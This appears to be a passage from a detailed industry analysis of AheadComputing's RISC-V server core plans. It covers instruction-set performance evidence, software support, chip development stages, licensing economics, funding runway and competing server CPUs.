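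The freedom to add instructions probably matters least for AheadComputing's own goal. The company promises to speed up ordinary software, which doesn't use custom instructions. A hyperscaler that compiles its own programs could benefit more, for instance by adding an instruction for a compression method it uses on every server. It would have to maintain a compiler that supports the instruction, and programs that use the instruction wouldn't run on other companies' chips.

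### How much the instruction set affects speed

The clearest recent evidence comes from Lin, Li and colleagues (2026). *SPEC CPU2026 Under the Microscope* reports SPEC CPU 2026 test results for an Intel Xeon 8480+, Amazon's Arm-based Graviton4 and the SpacemiT K3, a RISC-V chip, all using the same version of the GCC compiler. The table gives the paper's averages for the integer tests. The last column applies the iron law and assumes each chip ran at its top clock speed.

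| Chip | Instructions, relative to x86 | IPC | Top clock | Calculated time, relative to x86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Xeon 8480+ (x86) | 1.00 | 2.40 | 3.8 GHz | 1.0 |
| Graviton4 (Arm) | 1.01 | 3.32 | 2.8 GHz | 1.0 |
| SpacemiT K3 (RISC-V) | 1.08 | 1.00 | 2.15 GHz | 4.6 |

The Intel and Arm chips perform almost equally, although one relies on a fast clock and the other on high IPC. The K3 is far slower, but its extra instructions account for little of the gap. If it had run as many instructions as the Xeon, it would still have taken 4.2 times as long, because its IPC is 2.4 times lower and its clock is 1.8 times slower.

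An instruction set can also affect IPC, for example by making instructions harder to decode, and Lin and colleagues did not separate that effect from the effect of each core's design. But the instruction set's effect would have to be very large to explain the K3's low IPC. Graviton4 also uses simple instructions and had more than three times the K3's IPC.

Instruction counts differ more on the floating-point tests, which mostly come from science and engineering. The Arm and RISC-V chips each ran 25 percent more instructions than the Xeon on average, and the RISC-V chip ran 4.42 times as many in one physics simulation. A likely reason is that the Xeon's vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once, can each handle 512 bits. The integer tests better represent most of an agent's tools.

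Compilers can matter more than either. When the team replaced GCC 13 with GCC 15 on the same Intel machine, the chess program Stockfish ran 79 percent fewer instructions and finished in 42 percent of the original time. Results on most of the other tests barely changed.

*The Renewed Case for the Reduced Instruction Set Computer* (2016), a Berkeley report, also found a small difference in integer programs. x86 cores split complex instructions into simpler internal steps called micro-ops, and RISC-V's instruction count was within 2 percent of the number of x86 micro-ops. When programs used RISC-V's short forms of common instructions, the core fetched 8 percent fewer bytes of code than with x86. The report recommends letting the core fuse common pairs of simple instructions into one step, which would reduce the count further. RISC-V began at Berkeley, so the researchers had an interest in the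 result, but the 2026 tests gave similar results.

There is less evidence on power. *Toward Open ISA Supercomputing* (Venieri, Madella and colleagues, 2026) compared the 64-core Sophgo SG2044, a RISC-V server chip, with servers built on NVIDIA's Grace and an Intel Xeon. The SG2044 was 8 to 15 times slower on several workloads, but its energy efficiency was competitive on some of them. When generating text with llama.cpp, a program that runs language models on CPUs, it produced 17.4 tokens per second at 64 cores, against 14.0 for the Intel machine. It also produced the most tokens per joule, 0.209, compared with 0.159 and 0.017 for the other two.

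That is a good result for a chip made with an older 12-nanometer process, but it is weak evidence about the instruction set, because slow cores often use less energy per task than fast ones and text generation depends heavily on memory. In *What Eben Upton said about RISC-V*, Geerling concludes from similar comparisons that Arm isn't inherently more efficient than x86, and that each chip's design matters more.

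### Extensions and the RVA23 profile

RISC-V has a small set of basic instructions, and designers can add separate extensions for features such as multiplication, floating-point arithmetic, short instructions and vectors. A chip for a washing machine can leave out most of these extensions, which makes it smaller and cheaper.

This choice creates a problem for servers. A program compiled with vector instructions will crash on a chip that lacks them. Leaving them out lets the program run on every chip, but it then can't use the vector hardware on chips that have it. Software companies could ship several versions of each program, but they would have to build and test them all.

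RISC-V International tries to prevent this with profiles, which are fixed lists of extensions that a chip must have. It approved RVA23, the current profile for chips that run full operating systems, in October 2024. According to RISC-V International's *News and Updates*, RVA23 requires the vector extension and the hypervisor extension, which helps one machine run several operating systems separately. Cloud providers need the hypervisor extension to rent parts of a server to different customers. "Software vendors need portability to reduce their development and maintenance costs," Andrea Gallo of RISC-V International argued in HPCwire's *RISC-V Announces Ratification of the RVA23 Profile Standard*.

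Some extensions remain optional. RISC-V International's *RVA23 Profiles* explains that the encryption extensions are optional because countries have different rules about encryption. A program can check whether a chip has those instructions and use ordinary code if it doesn't. This works well for encryption, since only a few libraries need the check. x86 also has optional instructions and standard levels.

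In the short term, the new RVA23 profile made the split worse. Ubuntu, one of the most widely used Linux distributions, decided to require it from version 25.10, released in October 2025. When Holwerda (2025) reported the plan that July in *Ubuntu 25.10 to drop support for effectively all existing RISC-V hardware*, no RISC-V hardware on the market met the requirement. Fedora, another distribution, kept building its software on older boards. The K3 and other RVA23 chips should close this gap as they replace those boards, and a core that AheadComputing designs from scratch can include the full profile.

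RVA23 also leaves some questions about speed open. A program sometimes reads an eight-byte number from an address that isn't a multiple of eight. An RVA23 chip must support such reads but may do them very slowly, so GCC and Clang, the two main compilers, avoid them by default and use several smaller reads instead. Commenters argued over this in *RISC-V Is Sloooow*, a Hacker News discussion that todsacerdoti started in March 2026. Some blamed the standard, while others thought compilers should use the faster single read and let chipmakers catch up. Either way, a fast RISC-V core could lose a little speed because of rules its designers don't control.

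### Fedora's slow builds

The discussion was about *RISC-V is sloooow* (Juszkiewicz, 2026), a post by a developer who works on the RISC-V version of Fedora. He compared how long Fedora's machines took to build binutils, a package of programming tools. The x86 machine took 29 minutes, the 64-bit Arm machine 36, and the RISC-V board 143. The RISC-V board was also doing less work, because developers had turned off link-time optimization, a slow step that makes the finished programs faster.

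A colleague, Kashyap Chamarthy, replied that the same package had taken 67 minutes, including its tests, on another RISC-V board, the Milk-V Megrez. Juszkiewicz had used a StarFive VisionFive 2, which was not the fastest board available, and later added a 58-minute Megrez result to the post. Changing the board cut the time by more than half with the same instruction set. The 58-minute result was still twice the x86 time, but Juszkiewicz notes that people usually compare these boards' cores to Arm's Cortex-A55, one of Arm's smallest current designs. A fair test of the instruction set would need a large RISC-V core.

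Newer RISC-V chips have already narrowed the performance gap. Juszkiewicz (December 2025) found that an 80-core Arm desktop built Fedora packages faster by emulating RISC-V than real RISC-V boards could. *Fedora build benchmarks on SpacemiT K3 (RVA23 hardware)* (Chamarthy, writing as kashyapc, 2026) later reported that a K3 built the Linux kernel in 3 hours 24 minutes, compared with 6 hours in emulation on an x86 server and 9 hours on the older HiFive Premier P550 board.

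| Package | P550 | K3 | K3's speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| glibc (basic system library) | 3 h 46 min | 2 h 12 min | 1.7 |
| GCC (compiler) | 133 h 31 min | 63 h 53 min | 2.1 |
| LLVM (compiler tools) | 20 h 51 min | 9 h 21 min | 2.2 |
| Linux kernel | 9 h | 3 h 24 min | 2.6 |
| QEMU (emulator) | 6 h 4 min | 1 h | 6.1 |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 3 h 4 min | 18 min | 10.5 |

These figures are rough, and the K3's kernel and QEMU build times probably look better than they should, because errors forced kashyapc to leave debugging data out of those builds. The K3 is also still slow compared with other processors. GCC takes about 27 hours to build on x86, less than half the time it takes on the K3.

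Some server software, such as OpenSSL, needs tuning as well as porting. OpenSSL encrypts web connections, so almost every server uses it or something like it. A compiler can produce a working RISC-V version from the ordinary source code, but programmers write the busiest routines by hand for each instruction set. kashyapc attributes the unusual speedup to this handwritten code, much of which uses vector instructions that the P550 lacks. The build presumably benefits because it includes OpenSSL's own tests. Without the handwritten routines, even a very fast core would run OpenSSL much more slowly than it could.

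### Software support at the end of 2026

Debian has officially supported RISC-V since version 13, released in August 2025. *A big month for RISC-V* (Gloor, 2026) reports that Ubuntu released official RISC-V desktop images for version 26.10 in October 2026. It also describes progress on felix86, which runs x86 software on RISC-V.

Businesses often wait for Red Hat Enterprise Linux to support RISC-V because other software companies test their products on it. Red Hat's *RHEL 10 RISC-V developer preview* (2026) reached its third release that month. Programmers can use a preview to prepare their software, but few companies would run an important service on one.

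Fedora, where Red Hat tries out much of its new software, had not made RISC-V one of its primary architectures when Juszkiewicz wrote. Fedora releases a package only after every primary architecture has finished building it, so a slow one would delay the package for everyone. The RISC-V developers want hardware that builds binutils in under an hour with link-time optimization on, and that works as an ordinary rack server no one has to restart in person. Much of RISC-V's software problem therefore comes from its hardware, and AheadComputing could help solve it if its cores reach such servers.

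Some AI software, including llama.cpp, already compiles for RISC-V. So did 25 of the 26 SPEC programs that Lin and colleagues tried; the one that failed simulates fluid flow. But a CPU that manages NVIDIA's GPUs also needs CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming them. In August 2026, SiFive, another designer of RISC-V cores, introduced a server with CUDA support. The server, BigSky, has 32 cores and 256 GB of memory (Lilly, 2026, *SiFive Drives RISC-V Into The Data Center With BigSky Server Platform*). SiFive is aiming it at hyperscalers and software companies that want to port and tune their programs (Li, 2026, *SiFive BigSky brings RISC-V into data centers*). This suggests that much of that work remains to be done.

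Cloud services have little RISC-V hardware to offer. The French provider Scaleway began renting out small RISC-V machines in 2024, but Venieri and colleagues found only two commercial RISC-V processors for high-performance computing, both from Sophgo. George Huebner, who set up a RISC-V board to build software for the NixOS distribution, wasn't sure about recommending any current RISC-V chip (quoted in Holwerda, 2026, *NixOS bring-up on an Alibaba RISC-V board*).

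### What a data center would pay and gain

Google's move from x86 to Arm gives an idea of how much work it takes to change instruction sets. *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale* (Christopher, Crossan and colleagues, 2025) reports almost 40,000 changes to Google's code. Google could recompile nearly everything from source rather than translate finished x86 programs, which people used to assume such a move required. Most of the work was finding and fixing code, tests and settings that depended on x86. Google automated many of these steps and used AI for some of the fixes.

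A move to RISC-V should be easier for a company that already runs its software on Arm as well as x86. On x86, other cores see one core's writes to memory in their original order, while Arm and RISC-V allow more reordering. Programs that accidentally rely on the x86 order can fail on Arm, but once programmers fix them, they should also work on RISC-V. The cost of moving is largely the same for a thousand servers as for a million, so a hyperscaler can recover it from a small gain on each machine, but a company with a few racks can't.

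How well RISC-V works also depends on the kind of server. A CPU that manages GPUs runs a fairly short list of programs, including the operating system, drivers and serving software, and the operator controls them all. A server for agents' tools has to run whatever software the customers' projects need. If a coding agent is repairing a program that will run on x86, it should test the program on x86, because some errors appear on only one instruction set. A RISC-V machine could emulate x86, but the slowdown would cancel out much of the benefit of a faster core.

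That benefit may be modest. By the earlier estimates, a core 1.5 times as fast would shorten a typical coding task by 3.5 to 13 percent. An operator would also need spare RISC-V servers in case some failed, because its x86 and Arm machines couldn't take over until it had built and tested every program for them too. For most operators, a faster x86 or Arm chip would be the simpler purchase, even if it offered a somewhat smaller gain.

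## From core design to a chip that customers can buy

Data centers can't buy an AheadComputing processor until the company finishes its core and a customer builds a chip around it, which probably won't happen before about 2029. AheadComputing plans to have its first design made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, but has given no date. No tape-out, test chip or customer name was publicly known by early December 2026. By a rough estimate, salaries alone would use up the company's $53 million in early 2027, so it will almost certainly need more money before its core reaches the market.

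### Modeling, coding and checking the core

Architects start with a performance model, a program that imitates the core cycle by cycle. They can enlarge the reorder buffer in the model, run some test programs and see within days whether IPC rises. A detailed model typically simulates 100,000 instructions a second, so it takes about 33 hours to cover what a 4 GHz core with an IPC of three does in one second. Architects therefore test short samples of programs, which may miss important behavior. The model may also include a structure that no real circuit could operate within one cycle.

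Engineers then write the core in a hardware language such as SystemVerilog. Their code, called RTL (register-transfer level), specifies what the circuits calculate and store each cycle. This code is the main product of a company that licenses core IP. Writing and checking the code for a large new core usually takes two years or more.

Verification, or checking the code, is the larger part of the work. No one can test every case, since even a 64-bit adder has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs. Engineers run random programs on the simulated core and on a much simpler reference model, and look for the first difference in the results. They also use formal verification, which proves that a small part of the design always obeys a given rule. Before a chip exists, they can start Linux on emulators, machines that run the RTL far faster than ordinary simulation.

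The hardest bugs to find appear only when several rare events happen at once. One core might run a load early just as another core changes the same data and a misprediction forces the first core to discard some of its work. Akeana, another RISC-V startup, reports running trillions of verification cycles on its designs, but a 4 GHz chip gets through a trillion cycles in just over four minutes. A finished chip can therefore hit a bug on its first day that years of simulation missed.

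Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, a survey with 604 participants, found that verification takes about half of project time and that most projects run late. In the 2024 edition, only 14 percent of chip projects got a working design on the first attempt, down from 24 percent in the previous survey and about 30 percent historically, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*. The 2026 study found a further decline. Siemens sells verification software, so it benefits from concern about bugs, and the survey covers many kinds of chips besides CPUs.

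Errors in logic and function are the most common flaws that force a company to make a new version of a chip, according to eeNews Europe's *Survey shows continued decline in first time right IC design*. Some appear only when the whole system runs. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes products that fail even though every block passed its tests and the software started correctly in emulation. This risk is especially high for a company that licenses cores, because each customer will combine the core with memory controllers and low-level software that the licensor may never have tested. Designers usually add switches that can turn off a faulty feature, but using one may slow the chip.

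### Layout and tape-out

In physical design, engineers use software to turn the RTL into logic gates, place the gates on the chip and connect them with wires. Every signal has to arrive within one clock cycle, which lasts 250 picoseconds at 4 GHz. If one path takes 300 picoseconds, the core can run at only 3.3 GHz until the engineers shorten that path or split its work over two cycles. Splitting it may lower IPC, so they sometimes have to return to the RTL and repeat part of the verification.

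A new manufacturing process requires a new layout. AheadComputing could license only the RTL and leave the layout to its customers, but a very fast core depends heavily on careful layout, so customers may want a finished one for their chosen process. Each additional layout would add to AheadComputing's costs.

The next step is tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. The factory prints the chip in layers, shining light through a patterned plate called a photomask for each one. The most advanced processes use more than 60 layers, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor*. SemiAnalysis' *The EDA Primer From RTL to Silicon* reports that a set of masks costs tens of millions of dollars. At $20 million, one set would take two thirds of the January round.

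A small test chip can cost much less, because factories offer shared runs in which several companies put their designs on one set of masks and split the cost. Silicon is comparatively cheap in small amounts. TrendForce's *TSMC's 2nm Wafers Rumored to Soar to $30K Per Unit* (2025) cites a price of $30,000 for a wafer, the disc on which a factory makes many chips, so ten would cost $300,000. AheadComputing has not said which process it will use or whether it will share masks. Marr told SiliconANGLE only that major chip manufacturers had shown interest and that the first tape-out would go through TSMC.

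### The test chip

Two recent examples suggest that after tape-out, the first measurements may take about five months, and a board that customers can use at least six. Alchip (2024), a Taiwanese chip design company, announced in October 2024 that it had taped out a test chip for TSMC's 2-nanometer process, and expected results by the end of March 2025. Akeana taped out its 4-nanometer Alpine chip in December 2025 and planned to offer boards with it from the second half of 2026.

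Alpine also shows how many other parts a core needs. The chip has eight out-of-order cores, shared caches, and connections to memory and other devices, some of which Akeana got from other suppliers. Without fast memory, a test chip can't show how well a core runs ordinary programs. AheadComputing's test chip would need similar parts for the company to publish results for compilers, databases or agents' tools.

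When the chip arrives, engineers check whether it starts, what clock speed it reaches and how much power it uses. A small bug is tolerable because the chip won't be sold. Missing the clock target is worse, since a core with 25 percent higher IPC than a competitor's but a 20 percent slower clock would be no faster. Fixing a serious fault would require new masks and take several more months. SemiAnalysis notes that the first version of a large commercial chip rarely goes into production.

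### What the partners can contribute

AheadComputing has not described the roles of its four partners, but their businesses suggest some likely ones.

Alchip designs custom chips for other companies and could handle much of the layout and the work with TSMC. Alchip (2026) reported in March that it had several 2-nanometer designs in tape-out, so it has recent experience with the most advanced processes. Cadence sells chip design software, including tools that TSMC has certified for its 3- and 2-nanometer processes. It also sells ready-made blocks that have worked in silicon. Skyechip, a Malaysian company, designs memory interfaces and the connections between parts of a chip. A core developer needs both for a test chip but has little reason to design them itself.

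Tenstorrent's role is the least obvious, because it licenses a competing core, Ascalon X. That core approaches the IPC of Arm's Cortex-X line, according to xpu.pub's *Tenstorrent Licenses Ascalon RISC-V CPU and Tensix Neo NPU IP*. Tenstorrent uses the same designs in its own chips, which reassures buyers that they work. AheadComputing has no products, so it has to use its test chip to show that its design works. Tenstorrent could help by sharing software, or by supplying AI processors for a system that uses AheadComputing's CPU.

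### The customer's chip

Even after a test chip succeeds, a company that licenses the core still has the most expensive stage ahead. It has to add memory controllers, network connections and security features, then verify, lay out and manufacture the whole chip. International Business Strategies, a consulting firm, estimates that developing a fairly large 2-nanometer chip costs $725 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*. That includes about $314 million for software and about $154 million for verification.

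The estimate is probably high for many projects, because IBS gives maximum costs, according to ETNews' *Increase in costs for smaller micro-processes*, and a company can reuse suitable software and chip designs it already has. But the order of magnitude seems right, since SemiAnalysis also mentions hundreds of millions of dollars for a new chip. An older process would be much cheaper, at about $40 million for 28 nanometers according to ETNews, but a core built on it couldn't compete on speed.

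A customer with that much at stake will want measurements from real silicon. If AheadComputing taped out in early 2027, it could have them by the second half of the year. A customer that waited for the results would then need perhaps two or three years to design and correct its chip, so volume production would start in 2029 or 2030. The customer could start designing sooner from the RTL, but it would risk building an expensive chip around a core that turns out to be slow or faulty.

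Volume production adds more delays. The factory has to raise the yield (the share of chips on each wafer that work), and the customer has to test the chips under heat and long use. A cloud operator would normally try a small number of servers before ordering thousands. AheadComputing would have little control over this schedule, and a customer could cancel its chip for reasons unrelated to the core.

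### How a core design earns money

A core licensor usually charges a fee for access to the design and then a royalty on each chip sold. AheadComputing hasn't published its prices. In a hypothetical deal with a $10 million license fee and a 2 percent royalty, a customer selling a server chip for $1,000 would pay the fee plus $20 per chip.

| Chips sold | License fee | Royalties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
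| None | $10 million | $0 | $10 million |
| 100,000 | $10 million | $2 million | $12 million |
| 1 million | $10 million | $20 million | $30 million |

The customer pays the license fee early, regardless of sales, but pays royalties only after the chip ships, years later. If the customer cancels the chip, AheadComputing keeps the fee but receives no royalties. The company would therefore depend on license fees and investors for its first several years.

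Arm, which licenses core designs on a far larger scale, earned $670 million from royalties and $773 million from licenses and other sources in the quarter ending September 30, 2026, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *Arm第二财季营收14.43亿美元增27%，GAAP净利润降45%* (2026). Its customers reported shipping more than 10 billion chips, so Arm received an average of less than 7 cents per chip in royalties. At that rate, a million chips would bring in less than $70,000. The average includes huge numbers of very cheap chips, and royalties on server processors are much higher. A small company with one large core can't support itself at the average rate, so it needs customers who sell expensive processors.

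License income is also uneven. Most of Arm's growth in that quarter came from licensing (Hsiao, 2026, *Arm's quarterly revenue rises 27% as licensing outpaces smartphone-weighed royalties*). The quarter before, Arm earned $715 million from royalties and $574 million from licensing (Arm, 2026). Arm attributes part of the latest increase to the timing and size of a few large deals. It can wait for a late contract because royalties from older designs keep coming in, but a six-month delay could force AheadComputing to raise money on poor terms.

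### From cores to chiplets

Eclipse describes a plan in stages, from core IP "to modular chiplets and beyond." Marr adds a middle step she calls "Compute Subsystem IP," apparently the same as Eclipse's "core compute complex." The subsystem comes with the cores, shared cache and connections already joined, so the customer has less to design and test, and the licensor can charge more.

By the end of 2025, Arm had signed 21 subsystem licenses with 12 companies, and Arm says the product increases what it earns from each chip. To offer a subsystem, AheadComputing would have to do more verification and probably produce several layouts, but it wouldn't need to hold a large stock of chips. A customer that designs its own cache and connections might have little use for a subsystem, so the company would probably have to keep selling the core separately too.

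Selling chiplets would change the business more. Customers would buy finished silicon and avoid much of the cost of designing a processor for the newest manufacturing process, but AheadComputing would have to pay for masks, wafers, testing and unsold stock.

Suppose AheadComputing sold a chiplet for $200 that cost $120 to make. It would earn $80 on each, $60 more than the $20 royalty in the earlier example. If the mask set cost $30 million, the company would have to sell 500,000 chiplets for the extra income to cover the masks alone. It would also have to pay to fix any design fault itself, whereas a licensor can share that cost with the customer or leave the customer to pay it. The chiplet also has to fit the customer's package and use the same connection standard, which limits who can buy it.

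Selling its own chips could also put AheadComputing in competition with its licensees. A licensee might spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a chip with AheadComputing's core, then find AheadComputing offering a similar product to the same buyers. Licensees may ask for contract terms that prevent this, such as exclusive rights in one market, but those terms would restrict AheadComputing's later plans.

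Arm is already testing how customers react. It expects to deliver the first commercial units of the AGI CPU, its own data center processor, in the first quarter of 2027, and hopes for up to $2 billion in revenue from it over two fiscal years, 凤凰网 reports. TechRadar's *Startup formed by former Intel engineers* suggested in 2025 that such a move could help AheadComputing, since some Arm licensees might look for a supplier that doesn't compete with them. Eclipse's plan would eventually weaken that advantage, but chiplets would compete with customers less than complete processors would, and the "beyond" in the plan may never happen.

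### How long the money could last

AheadComputing doesn't publish its costs. Assuming each employee costs $250,000 a year, including salary, benefits and office space, a staff of 120 would cost $30 million a year, as much as the company raised in its January round.

The company had also spent part of its $53 million before that announcement. If the staff grew steadily from four people in July 2024 to 40 in February 2025 and 120 in January 2026, AheadComputing had paid for about 86 person-years of work by then. The table shows how long the remaining money would last if the staff stayed at 120, at three assumed costs per employee.

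| Assumed yearly cost per employee | Spent by January 2026 | Left | Money runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $17 million | $36 million | mid-2027 |
| $250,000 | $21.5 million | $31.5 million | early 2027 |
| $300,000 | $26 million | $27 million | October 2026 |

These dates leave out the cost of design software, emulators and the test chip. If those add up to $10 million, the money would run out about four months sooner in the middle case, in the fall of 2026. It could last longer if an early customer is paying for some of the work, or if AheadComputing has slowed its hiring. The company may also have raised money that it hasn't announced, as was the case for a few months in 2025.

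Even with another round of the same size, AheadComputing would have far less to spend than Arm, its main competitor. Arm spent $547 million on research and development in its latest quarter, excluding items such as employee stock awards. At that rate, AheadComputing's entire $53 million would last about nine days. The difference for comparable work is smaller because Arm develops many products besides its fastest core, but Arm can pay for several large cores at once and survive a failure.

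### Earlier CPU startups

Earlier companies with similar goals needed more money. Former Apple chip designers founded Nuvia in 2019 to build a fast Arm-based server processor. It raised $53 million in its first major round and another $240 million the next year. Qualcomm bought it for about $1.4 billion in 2021, before it had a product. Laptops with cores from Nuvia's team reached stores only in 2024, after three more years of work with Qualcomm's money and engineers.

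Soft Machines had a technical aim closer to AheadComputing's. It tried to increase IPC by spreading one program's work over several cores, and had raised about $125 million by the time it presented its design in 2014. Intel bought the company in 2016, before it brought a processor to market. Calxeda, which built low-power server chips around standard Arm cores, did ship products to customers. It raised about $100 million but ran out of money and shut down most of its operations in December 2013.

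All three raised about twice as much as AheadComputing has, or more. Nuvia and Calxeda planned to sell chips, which costs more than licensing a core, so AheadComputing's money may go further. But it also has to pay to develop a new high-performance core, whereas Calxeda used Arm's. Nuvia's sale shows that investors can do very well from a good team and an unfinished design. If a competitor of AheadComputing's licensees bought the company in a similar deal, the licensees would be less pleased than the investors.

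## Competing CPUs and the demand for them

Demand for server CPUs exceeded supply in late 2026, partly because of AI agents. Intel and AMD shipped 23 percent more of them in the third quarter than a year earlier, and prices rose sharply. The shortage is of limited help to AheadComputing, because buyers lack finished chips and a new core design adds no factory capacity. A chip with AheadComputing's core is also unlikely to ship before 2029. AMD, Intel and the large cloud companies already have newer server chips in use or on the way, and Arm and at least one other RISC-V startup plan to ship theirs before then.

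### Sales, shortages and prices

Server CPU shipments rose to 8.13 million in the third quarter of 2026 from 6.59 million a year earlier, according to *Third-quarter client CPU shipments declined* (Peddie, 2026). Peddie attributes 65.9 percent of these shipments to Intel and 34.1 percent to AMD, so the total excludes the Arm-based chips that Amazon, Google and Microsoft design for their own data centers. Using figures from Mercury Research, *AMD Snatches More Server CPU Share As Intel Rallies In Desktop Market* (Lilly, 2026) puts AMD's share at 35.5 percent.

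Revenue grew much faster than shipments. Intel's data center and AI segment took in $7.3 billion, 78 percent more than a year earlier (Blackwood, 2026, *Intel’s Q3’26 financial results*), after growing 59 percent in the second quarter (Martin, 2026, *Intel’s CPU Market Share Falls To 31-Year Low*). AMD's data center revenue rose 97 percent to $8.5 billion, but that includes its AI GPUs. For CPUs alone, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said only that server sales to cloud companies and to other businesses had each more than doubled (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*).

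Intel lost market share to AMD, so its shipments must have grown by less than 23 percent. If its data center segment sold only CPUs, revenue per chip would have risen by at least 44 percent. The segment also sells other products, and some customers chose more expensive models, so this is only a rough indication of how prices changed.

Reports on prices support it, though. *Intel confirms price hikes on select consumer and server CPUs* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Intel confirmed increases in July that made some Xeon server processors more than $1,000 more expensive. Prices in China reportedly rose by over 40 percent. *Intel and AMD sign long-term server CPU deals with Chinese customers* (James, 2026) describes contracts that guarantee customers there a volume for about a year without fixing the price. Customers who accept such terms are more worried about getting chips than about the price.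 *Intel, AMD sign long-term server CPU deals with Chinese clients* (AsiaOne, 2026) attributes the news of the contracts to two people familiar with the talks.

In *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand*, Martin (2026) reports that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, gave three reasons for the shortage. The Intel 3 manufacturing process yielded too few working chips, and production took too long. The whole industry was short of the advanced substrates on which Intel mounts its newest Xeons. And an explosion in October killed two workers at an Intel factory in Israel and shut it down, which will reduce shipments of older server CPUs. But an executive at a company that builds Intel-based systems for businesses told Martin that he hadn't seen a shortage, and suspected that server makers such as Dell had secured enough chips for ordinary corporate customers.

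A faster core would not fix any of these problems. A company that licensed AheadComputing's design would have to compete for TSMC's production capacity and for substrates like everyone else. AheadComputing would earn higher royalties if chip prices stayed high until 2029, but Intel is already spending heavily on new capacity. Strong sales during a shortage are also weak evidence of which kind of core customers prefer, since many will buy whatever is available.

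### How many CPUs per GPU

Many analysts, including Stokel-Walker (2026) in *Demand for data center CPUs has surged, and AI agents are responsible*, describe the new demand as a change in the ratio of CPUs to GPUs. A typical AI server has two CPUs for eight GPUs, while NVIDIA's Vera Rubin systems have one CPU for every two GPUs. The executive who spoke to Martin said that autonomous agents need one CPU per GPU, though his customers aren't building data centers for such agents yet.

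Peddie reports the opposite trend in cloud inference (running trained models for users), where the number of GPUs per CPU rose even though data centers kept adding CPUs. These can both be true if GPU purchases grew faster than CPU purchases.

The ratio also depends on which CPUs it includes. Suppose an operator has 100 servers, each with eight GPUs and two CPUs, or four GPUs per CPU. If it then buys 600 CPUs for separate servers that run agents' tools, the ratio falls to one to one, although the GPU servers are unchanged.

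The number of CPU cores per GPU has risen more than the number of CPU chips per GPU. The servers that Chung and colleagues tested had 64 CPU cores for eight GPUs, or eight per GPU. A Vera Rubin rack combines 72 GPUs with 36 CPUs of 88 cores each, or 44 per GPU. In the team's tests, slowdowns became a risk below four to eight cores per GPU, so the owner of such a rack has little reason to want more cores for managing the GPUs and might gain more from faster ones. That supports AheadComputing's argument, but NVIDIA already supplies the CPU in those racks and designed its core with the same argument in mind.

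### Where the 70 percent forecast comes from

In its January announcement, AheadComputing cited unnamed "industry forecasts" that AI will make up 70 percent of all data center workloads by 2030. SiliconANGLE credited the consulting firm McKinsey and called the quantity "data center compute demand," but neither its description nor AheadComputing's is quite right.

McKinsey's *The cost of compute* predicts that AI will account for about 70 percent of demand for data center capacity, measured in gigawatts of power. *Data center demands*, McKinsey's description of the article's main chart, puts AI's share at 156 of 219 gigawatts in 2030, or 71 percent. It dates the article to April 2025, before the surge in CPU sales.

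Power is a poor measure of the need for CPUs because GPUs use most of it. In a server with eight 1,000-watt GPUs and two 400-watt CPUs, the CPUs account for 9 percent of the processors' power. McKinsey's forecast would be almost the same if every such server had one CPU or three. The forecast also doesn't show how McKinsey would classify a server that only runs tools for agents, which looks like any other server to the company that powers it.

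The 70 percent figure comes from the middle of three scenarios, in which AI capacity grows by 125 gigawatts between 2025 and 2030. It grows by 78 gigawatts in the low scenario and 205 in the high one. If other demand stayed at 64 gigawatts in all three, AI's share would range from about 63 to 79 percent.

McKinsey's earlier article *AI power* instead used the same percentage for the share of data center demand that would be for facilities "equipped to host advanced-AI workloads." Those facilities can also do other work, and McKinsey expected generative AI to need only about 40 percent of total capacity. Agents mostly fall under inference, which McKinsey's *The future of AI workloads* puts at roughly 30 to 40 percent of data center demand by 2030. The property company JLL is more cautious about AI as a whole. Its *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* estimates that AI was about a quarter of data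 center workloads in 2025 and could be half by 2030.

McKinsey and JLL don't sell chips, although McKinsey lists reports from NVIDIA among its sources. Forecasts from chip companies need more caution. NextSilicon (2026), a startup developing a RISC-V server processor, quotes a projection that the data center part of the RISC-V market will grow by 33.1 percent a year from 2025 to 2034, to more than $200 billion. That implies a market of about $15 billion in 2025, when Intel's entire data center segment was earning about $16 billion a year and RISC-V server CPUs had hardly any sales. The projection may count every AI chip that contains a small RISC-V controller, in which case it has little to do with the processors NextSilicon and AheadComputing want to sell.

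### What buyers can already get

The table lists the main alternatives, with the highest core count in each family.

| Chip | Cores | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| AMD EPYC "Turin" | 192 | On sale since October 2024 |
| AMD EPYC "Venice" | 256 | Shipping since the third quarter of 2026, in the cloud from early 2027 |
| Intel Xeon 6 | 128 fast or 144 efficient | On sale since 2024 |
| Intel Xeon 6+ | 288 efficient | Current generation |
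| NVIDIA Vera | 88 | Scheduled for the second half of 2026 |
| Arm AGI CPU | 136 | First commercial deliveries due in early 2027 |
| Amazon Graviton4 | 96 | For rent since 2024 |
| Amazon Graviton5 | 192 | Announced in December 2025 |
| Microsoft Cobalt 200 | 132 | Announced in November 2025 |

AMD is probably the hardest of these to displace. Kovar reports that Su called Turin the most widely deployed EPYC generation in the public cloud, with more than 540 types of rentable machine. OpenAI chose Turin to manage the first AI chips it designed itself. AMD describes a 64-core version, the EPYC 9575F, as "tailor made" for servers with GPUs. For Venice, AMD has designed Helion, a rack without GPUs that holds 144 of the chips and can run nearly 74,000 threads at once, or 512 per chip and two per core.

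Oracle plans to use Intel's next server processor, Diamond Rapids, in its cloud, according to Blackwood. Intel has presented the chip as suited to AI agents, but the company's immediate problem is making enough of its current chips.

NVIDIA and Arm are newer to this market. Vera's core, Olympus, uses the Arm instruction set but is NVIDIA's own design. Its front end handles ten instructions per cycle, tied with Arm's C1-Ultra for the widest on the market, according to xpu.pub's *NextSilicon Arbel Targets RISC-V Servers*. Each core can run two threads. Arm's AGI CPU normally runs at 3.2 GHz, can briefly reach 3.7 GHz, and uses up to 300 watts.

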